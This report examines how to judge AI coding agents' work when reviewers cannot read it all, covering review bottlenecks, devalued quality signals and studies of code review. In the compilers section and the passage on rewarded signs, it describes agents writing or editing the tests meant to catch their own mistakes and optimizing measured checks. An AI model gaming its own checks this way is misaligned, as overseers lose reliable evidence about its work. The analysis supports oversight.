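# Verifying the quality of AI-produced work that reviewers cannot check directly

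## What it means to be unable to check work directly

Software quality assurance checks whether a program does what it should before people rely on it. For decades, one of its central practices has been to have a second person read the code. This is harder with coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input, because they can produce more than their users have time to read. Some users never learned to program and could not read the code anyway. They still have to decide whether the work is good enough to use, and they have to base that decision on something other than reading and understanding it. Research and mathematics are two extremes of the same problem, since a research finding may have no test that settles it, while a mathematical proof can be written in a form that a machine can check completely.

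### One change, from request to release

Suppose a company sells booking software to dental clinics, and a manager there asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets patients pay in monthly instalments. A few hours later, the agent submits 4,000 new lines of code across 60 files. Every automated test passes. The manager has to decide whether to release the feature to customers this week.

The request was two paragraphs of English that left many points open, such as what happens when a patient cancels treatment after the second instalment, and the agent guessed at them. The manager never wrote a specification, which would have settled such points in advance by stating what the software must do, separately from how it does it.

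The agent works in its own copy of the company's code. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, submitted for review before merging. The pull request contains a description and a line-by-line list of what the change adds and removes. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, distinguish five roles of a pull request. It groups changes for integration, gives reviewers a place to discuss them, records the reasons for them, records who proposed and approved them, and lets outsiders offer code to a project they can't change directly. A pull request that somebody approves without reading can still play every role except review, so its record may look complete.

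Opening the pull request sets off the automated tests. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. The oracle can be an expected value, a rule, a reference program or a person. One test of the new feature might bill a patient 300 euros over three months and check for three charges of 100 euros. The company's dashboard also shows test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

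The change then goes to a colleague for review. If she reads it, understands it and approves it, she has made a direct check, because she has examined the work itself. If she approves it because the automated checks passed and the agent did well last month, she has relied on proxies, which are observable things that people use as signs of quality because they have tended to accompany it. After approval, the change is merged into the shared code and then released to customers. Many companies prefer a staged release, in which they expose a change to a few users first and widen the release only if measurements stay good. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process, from peer review and automated tests through a staged rollout to engineers who watch the logs and withdraw a change that causes trouble. A fault that passes every check and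 is found only after release is called an escaped defect.

### Three reasons a direct check fails

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the success of a direct check into a formula. Write *s* for the verdict that a person reaches after examining an agent's output with the intended task in mind, *t* for the true verdict, and *A* for a measure of agreement between them, such as accuracy. The verifiability of the work is the expected agreement:

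V = E[A(s, t)]

The formula needs careful handling because a reviewer who approves everything unread scores 0.95 on accuracy if 95 of every 100 changes are sound. It is also impossible to compute V while the true verdict is unknown. Still, the formula focuses on the right quantity, the accuracy of the reviewer's verdict. That accuracy can suffer because there is too much to review, because the reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge, or because the property in question isn't visible in the code.

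The most familiar problem is volume, where the reviewer could judge any page of the work but doesn't have time to read them all. At ten seconds a line, the 4,000 lines of the instalment feature take eleven hours to read. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a practitioner whose weekly commits (saved sets of changes) grew from a few hundred lines before coding agents to between 10,000 and 20,000 after. Reading those at the same pace would take 28 to 56 hours a week. Agents also tend to write more than they need to. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches were consistently longer than the reference solutions, even where success rates were high.

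When there is more work than a team can read but every part of it is readable, the team can add reviewers, require smaller pull requests, direct reviewers to the riskiest files or have them read a random sample. Sampling is good for estimating how common faults are but bad for finding a rare one, because a reader who samples a tenth of the lines has a nine-in-ten chance of missing a single fatal line.

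More time or a smaller change does not help a reviewer who lacks the skill to judge even one page. Ferris and Bonilla's case study describes a healthcare practice whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. She used coding agents to build the platform that ran the practice's scheduling, payroll and note-taking. She could not have built it alone, and she lacked the skill to judge its source code. Milder forms of her position may be common. Wang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from AI tools and the most difficulty in reviewing the output.

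Experts may instead be unable to check work because they lack context. An engineer who joins the booking company on Monday can follow each line of the instalment code without knowing that the accounting export breaks when an invoice has two due dates. Agents may make this worse over time. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. The advantage largely disappeared when the participants later had to extend the program without the agent.

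A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to check the work can bring in somebody who has it, or turn the question into one the reviewer can answer. The healthcare operator did the second wherever she could, by trying new pages and workflows in staging (a private copy of the system) and judging whether they behaved as she intended. The agent's explanation may also help, but it comes from the same source as the code and may repeat the same misunderstanding.

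Finally, even a skilled, patient reader cannot verify some properties by reading the work. Whether a backup can be restored depends on the storage, the encryption keys and whether last night's job finished. An expert could find no fault in the backup script even though the stored file is empty. On the healthcare platform, several monitors confirmed that intermediate steps of the backup process had occurred, but this did not establish that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A separate report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 80 of 100 expected checks returned a result and 76 of those passed, such a report would show a pass rate of 95 percent.

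A team can check the backup by restoring it on a spare machine and comparing the records with the originals. No test of maintainability is as decisive. To estimate whether the instalment code will be easy to change in two years, the team can time a programmer new to the code as they make a trial change. It can also track repair costs as they arise, but until then it has to rely on proxies, even if it hires more or better reviewers. A company that treats all its trouble checking work as a problem of volume may therefore pay for more reviewers and still not know whether its backups work.

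### Four parts of quality

Judging whether a change is "good" also means answering several questions. The instalment feature can pass every test and still fail in any of four ways.

| Part of quality | What the manager needs to know | Evidence that bears on it | A failure that green tests would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Does the program compute the right charges? | Tests with a sound oracle; comparison with a specification | Splitting 100 euros three ways loses a cent, and no test uses an amount that divides unevenly |
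| Security | Can an outsider misuse it? | Attempted attacks, vulnerability scanners, expert review | A patient who changes a number in the web address sees another patient's payment plan |
| Maintainability | Can people alter it later at a reasonable cost? | Trial changes, repair times after release | The agent copied the tax calculation into five places |
| Fitness for the purpose intended | Did the clinics need this? | Clinic staff using the feature | Clinics wanted to approve each plan, and the feature grants one to every patient |

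Evidence from one row of the table transfers poorly to the next. Wang and colleagues point out that unit tests, the small automated tests that dominate benchmarks for coding agents, capture only a narrow notion of functional correctness. These tests therefore bear mainly on the top row. Adams and colleagues track safety at Meta through production incidents and reverts, which are changes that engineers withdraw after merging, but code that works today and will be very hard to modify next year may cause neither.

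Evidence about security also applies narrowly. Ferris and Bonilla compared the healthcare platform's checks with four public security references and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82.1 percent. That is a respectable result for an operator who had not consulted the references while building up her checks. However, Ferris and Bonilla state explicitly that it does not establish that the platform is secure, and it is not evidence that the payroll is correct.

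A reviewer's limits also differ from row to row. The healthcare operator could not judge the security of her code by reading it, but she was probably the best judge of whether a scheduling page suited her practice. A professional programmer from outside the practice might be in the opposite position.

### How much code there is to check

The best-known counts come from GitHub, the largest host of shared code. In September 2026, about 110 million pull requests began as an agent's draft, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual Octoverse report. They made up over 40 percent of all pull requests, up from 17 percent in March, and the count was roughly six times the March one. Treude and Baltes cite a figure of more than 17 million agent-opened pull requests a month and date it to June 2026, but it probably belongs to March. That date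 fits the sixfold increase, and the podcast AI & I gives it in its introduction to an interview with GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle. For September 2025, DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026) gives about 4 million, relaying The Information. These numbers imply growth of roughly 27-fold over the full year, but that figure is approximate because GitHub may not have counted in the same way each time.

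Much of this code may have no users, and an abandoned weekend project needs no quality assurance. @IT reports that about 55 percent of commits since June 2026 went to new repositories. But projects are also accepting more code. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that merges in September were nearly four times their level a year earlier. Projects merged 90 percent of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86 percent of those in which GitHub detected no agent. A merge shows that a project accepted the code, but only one person may have glanced at it. *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 78.9 percent of agent pull requests in a sample of 25,264 from mid-2025 passed through a single developer.

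Meta's figures describe a single company, where changes normally go into products that people use. Adams and colleagues report that significant lines of code per human-landed change ("landed" is Meta's term for "merged") rose by 105.9 percent over one year. They also report that changes per developer per month rose by 51 percent, and they attribute more than 80 percent of that increase to agentic AI. If both figures describe the same body of work, each developer now sends out about 3.1 times as much code as a year before (2.059 × 1.51). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending.

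Adams and colleagues present these numbers to motivate a tool that automates part of Meta's review, so they had reason to stress the backlog. But the direction of the trend is not unique to Meta. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites an analysis by DX, a firm that studies developer productivity, which found that the median pull request grew by 64 percent.

### The precedent of compilers

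Programmers have stopped reading the code that machines run once before. Until the 1950s, they wrote much of it by hand as machine instructions. A compiler generates those instructions from a program in a more readable language, and FORTRAN, which its designers described in 1957, made this practical on a large scale. Ferris and Bonilla recount that checking every generated instruction then became less and less practical, and programmers came to rely on other forms of assurance.

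The methods that replaced reading compiled code all check whether a compiled program behaves as its source program prescribes, but they differ in how many source programs they cover.

- A conformance suite checks the claim for a fixed list of programs with known correct results. The US National Bureau of Standards published test programs of this kind for FORTRAN in 1973.
- Translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced in 1998, leaves the compiler itself unproven. After each run a separate checker tries to show that this particular output matches this particular source.
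- A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof that covers every program it accepts. McCarthy and Painter proved a compiler for arithmetic expressions correct in 1967, and Leroy described the verification of a realistic one in 2009.
- Randomized differential testing, which Yang and colleagues applied to C compilers in 2011, feeds random programs to several compilers and compares the results. Any disagreement on a program with only one correct result exposes a fault in at least one compiler, even if nobody knows the right answer.

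The history is encouraging in one respect, because people came to depend on code that almost nobody reads and had reasons for doing so. But the process was slow, with fifty-two years between the FORTRAN paper and Leroy's.

Ferris and Bonilla call the analogy between compilers and coding agents limited. Its main weakness is in P, the claim that the output behaves as the input prescribes. The language definition largely fixes the meaning of a program given to a compiler, but an agent has to infer what the user wanted from a request in English. For an agent, P has no exact meaning until somebody writes a specification, and that person can also misstate what the user wanted. Agents also act on systems that change, such as databases and live services, so a second run may not reproduce the first.

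Meta makes a similar distinction in its review rules. Some changes come from a deterministic program that applies one fully specified transformation across the codebase. Engineers can vet that transformation once, and the resulting changes then skip individual AI review. When a language model generates the changes, each one must pass risk scoring and automated review, because the output can vary from case to case. This resembles translation validation, except that the automated reviewer is itself a language model and returns a judgement instead of the proof that a compiler's checker returns.

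The other weakness is that a coding agent, unlike a compiler, may edit the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes, and it often writes them in the first place. Wang and colleagues note that developers rarely build a test suite before they prompt an AI tool, so the tests arrive with the code and no longer count as independent evidence. Checks are independent when they do not tend to be wrong about the same cases. If the agent took "monthly" to mean every 30 days, its code would charge patients every 30 days and its test would expect that, so the test would pass. The manager at the booking company would then have to check the tests as well as the code. Meta guards against one version of this problem. Its engineers give their agent a set of standing instructions for each type of change, and changes made under any set with the word "test" in its name cannot merge without human review.

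## Why a sign of quality stops being informative

A proxy helps a reviewer only if good work shows it more often than bad work does. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It divides the share of careful work that shows the sign by the share of careless work that shows it:

LR = P(sign | careful) / P(sign | careless)

A reviewer who sees the sign should multiply her earlier odds that the work is careful by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however impressive the sign looks.

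### A repository made in half an hour

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that he used to be fairly sure an author had taken care over a project if its repository (the code and its history) had a hundred commits, automated tests and a good readme (the page that introduces the project). With a coding agent, he can now produce such a repository in half an hour, including tests for every line. He can't tell it from a carefully made one by looking, even among his own projects.

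A hypothetical example shows how much information a reviewer loses when signs of quality become common. Suppose half of all repositories are careful work, and 80 percent of the careful ones and 10 percent of the careless ones show all three signs. Careful repositories are then 8 times as likely to show the signs, so seeing them moves the odds of careful work from even to 8 to 1, and the probability from 50 to 89 percent. Now suppose agents add the signs to nearly every repository, so that 99 percent of the careful ones and 90 percent of the careless ones show them. Careful repositories are then only 1.1 times as likely to show the signs, and seeing them raises the probability of careful work from 50 to only 52 percent.

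A repository that lacks the signs is still unlikely to be careful work. The chance is 18 percent with the older shares and 9 percent with the newer ones. But only about 1 repository in 18 now lacks the signs, compared with more than half before, so a rule of rejecting such repositories will rarely apply.

A reviewer can also easily count the same evidence several times. If the commits, the readme and the tests each have a ratio of 2, the reviewer can multiply them to get 8, as long as each sign appears independently of the others among equally careful projects. If one prompt produces all three, the second and third add no information and the ratio stays at 2.

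### Three causes, three repairs

A sign of quality can lose its value because it becomes easy to produce. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave economists the standard model of why the difficulty matters. In this model, a sign is informative when good producers can make it more easily than bad ones, so that only the good producers find the reward worth the effort. Suppose a reputation for care is worth ten days of work to a software library's developer. A developer who understands the code can write a full set of tests in five days, while one who threw the code together would need fifteen, so only the first will write them. Once an agent can write the tests for either developer in half an hour, both libraries will have them.

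The solution is to find a sign that remains harder to attach to poor work than to good work. Making a sign equally hard to attach to all work would not help, because careful authors would drop out along with careless ones. Willison now looks for evidence that somebody has used the software, ideally every day for two weeks. An agent cannot shorten the two weeks, and a person who depends on broken software every day suffers from its faults. For large companies, he suggests a stricter requirement that at least two other giant enterprises have used the product successfully for six months. Anyone can claim that a product has been used, so the buyer needs to be able to ask the earlier users.

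Tools that make a sign of quality easier to produce don't always make it useless. Bo Cowgill's forthcoming paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, which he discusses in a podcast episode of the same name, concludes that generative AI makes signals less informative about skill under some conditions and more informative under others. In the repository example, an agent that helped only careful authors would raise the share of them who show the sign from 80 to 99 percent and leave the share of careless authors at 10 percent, so the ratio of the two shares would rise from 8 to 9.9.

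A sign can also stop being informative when someone rewards the producer for showing it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as a warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the same time, higher pay for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed wage, even when a good, objective measure of output exists. For example, a team that earns a bonus for each repair it closes may mark more repairs as closed but do less repair work. The sign can even become more common in bad work than in good work, which makes it evidence of worse work.

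The solution here is to stop tying the reward to the sign of quality. An employer can do this by paying a fixed wage, but the developers of a coding agent have no exact equivalent, because training has to optimize some score. They can still keep some checks out of both training and the agent's instructions, such as held-out tests that the agent never sees. The agent then has no reason to work towards those checks at the expense of everything else.

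Finally, the work and the sign of its quality may come from the same source and contain the same mistakes, as when an agent misreads "monthly" and then writes a test based on that misreading. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty, and that sound code always passes the tests. If tests from an independent source catch 15 of the 20 faults, 85 changes pass and 5 of those are faulty. Now suppose the agent writes the tests itself, and 12 of the 20 faults come from misread requests. Its tests repeat the misreadings, so they miss all 12. If they catch 6 of the other 8, 94 changes pass and 14 of those are faulty. The likelihood ratio of a passing test, meaning how many times more likely a sound change is to pass than a faulty one, falls from 4 to 1.4, although the agent's tests may look just as thorough.

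To repair this, someone has to get evidence from a source that does not share the misunderstanding. At the booking company, a clinic's bookkeeper could write down the charges she expects before she sees the feature. The other repairs would not help, because an agent that spent a week on its tests, with no reward for passing them, would still test for payments every 30 days.

### Cover letters on a freelance platform

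In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what happened to cover letters as a sign of quality when AI made them easy to write. They studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief cover letter. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and the 2.7 million applications to them, from January 2021 to July 2024, with job budgets of 30 to 250 dollars. They split the sample at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The platform added its own letter-writing tool in April 2023.

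Employers on the platform need a quick way to sort applicants. In Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that around 60 applications arrive within a few minutes. The average job in the sample received 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the letters from 0 to 18 on nine questions. The five questions about whether the worker had tailored the letter to the job counted double. A letter that nearly copied another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's by no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other. Galdin and Silbert estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application.

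| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score, from 0 to 18 | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing with a five-star rating, per extra point of letter score | +1.7 percentage points | None |

The last row matters most to someone choosing a worker. The later sample contains only 1,659 hired workers, compared with 8,185 in the earlier one, but it is large enough to rule out an effect per point as big as before. The letters' scores varied more than they had earlier, but the differences no longer predicted who would do the job well.

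Effort remained a good sign of quality. With the letter's score, the price and the worker's reputation held constant, doubling the time spent on an application was associated with a 3.5-point higher chance of the job finishing with five stars before ChatGPT, and a 3.2-point higher chance in the later period. But employers can't see that time. Before ChatGPT, the same worker's letters scored higher when she spent longer on them, whereas among letters from the platform's AI tool, more time was associated with a lower score. The average application took only about a minute and a half, but that small effort had been enough to reveal something about the worker.

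Employers seem to have adjusted only partly, because they still favoured better letters after the letters had stopped predicting good ratings. The letters may still have predicted something else that employers valued. The ratings also cover only hired workers. An employer who hires somebody despite a poor letter probably has another reason to trust them, which makes letters look less informative than they are. That problem exists in both periods, so it does not easily explain the drop.

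Galdin and Silbert estimated how the loss affects hiring by fitting a model to data from before ChatGPT and then removing the letters from the model. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The overall hiring rate fell by only 1.5 percent, and average wages fell by 5 percent.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform and also found that AI made cover letters less informative. Employers gave more weight to past work on the platform instead, and the paper found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. The small changes in the totals described above help to explain this last result, since a platform can fill about as many jobs at about the same wages while giving more of them to the wrong people.

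### What managers learn from counting output

Managers also rely on signs when they count commits or lines of code to judge how much a team has produced. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested how well such counts track finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who took up AI coding tools and matched each with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, since a developer from the same year might be using AI privately. They then compared the changes in weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

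The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on their own. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of each generation and added up the estimates.

| What the manager counts | Level with all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
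| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager who judged by lines of code would conclude that the team had become 17 times as productive, but releases rose by 30 percent. The release figure covers a smaller group because it excludes developers who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. Some of the extra lines may also be padding, but that would not explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

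Developers may take up a new tool just as they start a big project, which would bias the comparison. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Developers who adopted Docker made 23 percent more commits in the long run, while those who adopted agents that work alongside the developer made 109 percent more. Even if the whole Docker effect were bias, most of the measured gain from these agents would remain.

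Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with effort at the stage itself. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how well one can replace the other, and their estimate of 0.25 means that more code is a poor replacement for missing review. A second number, θ, is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the stage before rises by 1 percent. If effort at the later stage stays fixed, even unlimited input multiplies that stage's output by at most

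(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

With the fitted values of 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, the limit is about 1.59, a gain of 59 percent. Autocomplete, which acts only on the writing of code, raised lines by 228 percent and files by 51 percent. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, and they chose its values to fit the autocomplete data, so the close match is not a separate test of the model. It does suggest measuring output by whatever is still scarce. Counting lines made more sense when writing them took up much of the work.

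The release of an app has become a weaker sign that people will use it. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise on the App Store, Google Play or the Chrome Web Store. During 2025, the share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent.

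The additional apps may not be bad. Demirer and colleagues point out that users have limited attention and may not have discovered them, and their data cannot distinguish this from low quality. A smaller share of successes can also mean more successes in total, since 14 percent of 100,000 is more than 21 percent of 50,000. The study could infer quality only from indirect evidence such as ratings and downloads, and its developer data cover only public repositories. A company that counts its own releases still has to check separately whether they work.

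### If average quality has risen

Signs of quality would matter less if agents had made most work good. Willison admits that a repository made in half an hour may be as good as one made with care. Care was only a proxy for quality, and an agent may produce sound code without anyone taking much care over it.

Better-looking work is poor evidence of better quality. On Freelancer.com, the average cover letter score rose by 45 percent, but the share of jobs that workers completed was 99 percent of its earlier level. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters most for weaker applicants. The letters therefore became better on average but less informative. The improvements were mainly in standardized passages that influenced recruiters less, and they did not lead to more interview invitations.

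Still, suppose the average really has improved, so that 90 percent of repositories are now sound instead of half. Under the old conditions, a reviewer who accepts every repository with good signs accepts 400 sound ones and 50 bad ones out of 1,000. Under the new conditions, 99 percent of sound repositories and 90 percent of bad ones have good signs, so she accepts 891 sound ones and 90 bad ones. She gets more than twice as much sound work, and the bad share of what she accepts falls from 11 to 9 percent, which is an improvement for somebody choosing among hobby projects.

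The signs barely lowered the share of bad repositories. It would have been 10 percent if she had accepted everything, and it is about 9 percent among the 981 she accepted. She also has no way of telling which 90 of those are bad. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a fault does. If a thorough check takes an hour and would find the fault, checking all 981 saves time overall when a missed fault would cause more than about 11 hours of work. A fault in a payroll system can easily cause more than that.

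An informative sign would let the reviewer skip most of that checking, even with the higher average. With the old shares of 80 and 10 percent, 730 of the 1,000 repositories would show the sign, and only 10 of those would be bad. She could accept them unread and check the other 270, which would contain 90 of the 100 bad ones. With the new shares, only 19 repositories would lack the sign, and checking all of them would find 10 of the 100 bad ones.

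## Code review by people

When the usual signs no longer separate careful work from careless work, a team can fall back on having a colleague read each change. How much this helps depends on how well the colleague reads, and studies from before coding agents were already mixed on what reviewers find.

### What review delivered before agents

Formal code review began in 1976, when Michael Fagan described how teams at IBM inspected code. A team planned the inspection, heard an overview from the author, prepared individually and then met to go through the code. The author then fixed the faults, and somebody checked the fixes. According to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), this process took up to 3 percent of a project's total effort.

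Pull requests replaced the inspection meeting with written comments that colleagues make when they have time. Each review is quicker than an inspection, but most teams review nearly every change, so the total time is substantial. Citing research at Google, Monperrus estimates that developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working time on review.

Developers expected code review to find defects, but when Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied it at Microsoft in 2013, most comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about the author's intent. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford published *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, also about Microsoft, in 2015. As Monperrus summarizes it, reviewers there rarely caught deep logic errors, and review was mainly valuable for spreading knowledge of the code and keeping it maintainable. A reviewer of the booking company's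 instalment feature would probably notice that the tax calculation appears in five places, but would be less likely to notice that a patient who cancels on the day of a payment still gets charged.

Counts of comments don't show how many faults reviewers miss. If 5 of 100 comments concern serious faults, the reviewers may have found all 5 that existed or only 5 out of 50. Review may also prevent faults that never show up in comments, because an author who expects a colleague to read the code has a reason to check it first.

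### The case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus argues that teams should stop requiring a person to review every change. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers miss deep faults, especially in agents' code, which tends to look plausible even where it is wrong.
2. The time people have for review does not grow with the amount of code that agents produce.
3. Agents can perform every function of review at least as well as people, and at lower cost.
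4. Teams should therefore let agents approve routine changes.

He relies on existing studies and reports no new experiment. Under his proposal, an independent agent would review each change, and a person would step in if that agent reported uncertainty or the change crossed a set level of risk. He would also keep human review for new architecture, for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility, and for changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen.

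The exception for unseen requirements could be very large. It would cover the booking company's instalment feature, for example, because nobody wrote a specification for it. The practical dispute is therefore about which changes are routine and who decides.

Some organizations already have firm rules for or against human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. It also cites guidelines from the Debian project and the security organization OWASP that require human review of every pull request.

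### How many faults reviewers miss

Monperrus claims that reviewers of agents' code end up approving it as a formality, because it looks correct, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. He cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, but it was published long before coding agents existed, so it can't show how people review code written by agents.

Newman and colleagues offer more recent evidence from a large software company where developers have wide access to AI tools. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The survey ran in July and August 2026 and drew 2,590 usable responses, from about 9 percent of the people invited. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so most questions comparing current code review with review before AI tools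 drew a few hundred answers each.

Twenty-seven percent of those who rated how often they met particular problems said they saw subtly incorrect code at least half the time. Forty percent said this happened more than it used to, and 26 percent said it happened less. One interviewee described a change that fixed the reported problem but broke the way people view their mail about 99 percent of the time. The team noticed only after merging the change.

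These answers support the idea that plausible faults have become more common, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because reviewers can report only faults that somebody eventually found. A team could measure its own miss rate by planting known faults in changes and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 12 of 40, their detection rate would be about 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 18 to 45 percent. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, but would be more informative than the number of comments or approvals.

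### Reviewers' hours and the queue

The best evidence on whether review can keep up with coding agents comes from a working paper by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the November 2026 version, which has not yet been peer reviewed. The working paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, using data from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineering work. Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after they adopted coding agents, making use of differences in when they adopted them.

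| What Chen and Stratton measured | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review (estimate) | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding (estimate) | −22.7% |
| Completed tasks in the firms' trackers | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

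An earlier version of the paper showed the average review process lengthening from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The slowdown may be fairly recent. When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version covering 500 companies, it said pull requests in its own data were moving faster.

Monperrus's premise about capacity is too strong for these firms. Review labour grew almost exactly as much as the number of lines, so each line received about as much labour as before, if the two estimates are comparable. Firms did this by moving people from coding to review. The October version also found that the share of employees who took part in review rose by 14 percent, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

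The delays grew anyway, possibly because reviewers were already busy. In the simplest queueing model, a change takes on average

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

days to get through review, where μ is the number of changes that reviewers can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle 10 a day and 8 arrive, the average is half a day. With 9 arrivals it is a full day, and with 9.5 it is two. A small mismatch between arrivals and capacity can therefore cause a long delay. At the software company Assembled, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after it adopted coding agents, as its chief technology officer reports in *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026). The company responded by building an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes.

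Moving people from coding to review can't continue indefinitely. If review took 10 to 15 percent of developers' time before agents, then reading three times as much code with the same care would take 30 to 45 percent. Reading ten times as much would take all of their time or more. New staff can't take on the extra review quickly, because reviewers need to know the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who were already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of reviews.

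Chen and Stratton also simulated software output over the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises 341.4 percent. These figures depend on their model, but they show why managers will want faster reviews. Woodruff warns that a firm can speed up reviews by making changes easier to understand or by letting people approve changes they haven't understood, and that a dashboard of approval times would look the same in both cases.

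### Approval without attention

When reviewers lack time, changes wait in the queue. A short queue doesn't guarantee careful review, though, because an inattentive reviewer may approve changes within minutes. More staff would reduce the wait but do little about a reviewer who approves everything because her manager counts merges.

After reading Chen and Stratton, Woodruff concluded that the typical firm responds to the large increase in code by "reading harder", because review at their firms had become slower and produced more comments. He withdrew his earlier claim that most teams respond by approving changes as a formality.

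The comments are weaker evidence for this than they seem. UA.News reports that comments per pull request rose by 35 percent in the October version, and that AI agents left 23.3 percent of all review comments. If the total includes the agents' comments, and agents left almost none before adoption, then the number of pull requests that used to receive 100 comments would now receive 135, about 104 of them from people. Human comments per pull request would have risen by only about 4 percent.

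Longer review times are also ambiguous evidence of attention, since a reviewer who switches between more pull requests will take longer to finish each one without reading it more closely. The share of pull requests in which reviewers required changes nearly doubled, which is better evidence because reviewers who approve everything unread do not request changes. However, AI comments may have prompted some of these requests.

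Developers' own accounts are less reassuring. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 35 percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Forty-seven percent said this had become more common, and 19 percent said less common. Forty-two percent felt more pressure to review quickly, and 13 percent felt less. More than half reported having less patience and focus for review. One interviewee said that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

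How reviewers respond to this pressure seems to depend partly on management. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a company whose leaders had told developers to double their output with AI. The load per reviewer roughly doubled, and automated review overtook human review. By contrast, people still did most of the reviewing at Chen and Stratton's firms, although 79.1 percent had adopted AI review tools.

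More changes may now skip human review, according to figures from Faros AI, another company that sells tools for measuring engineering work. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear it just changed its address* cites Faros's 2026 report on 22,000 developers. Under high AI adoption, 31 percent more pull requests merged with no human review, and the median review time rose by 441 percent.

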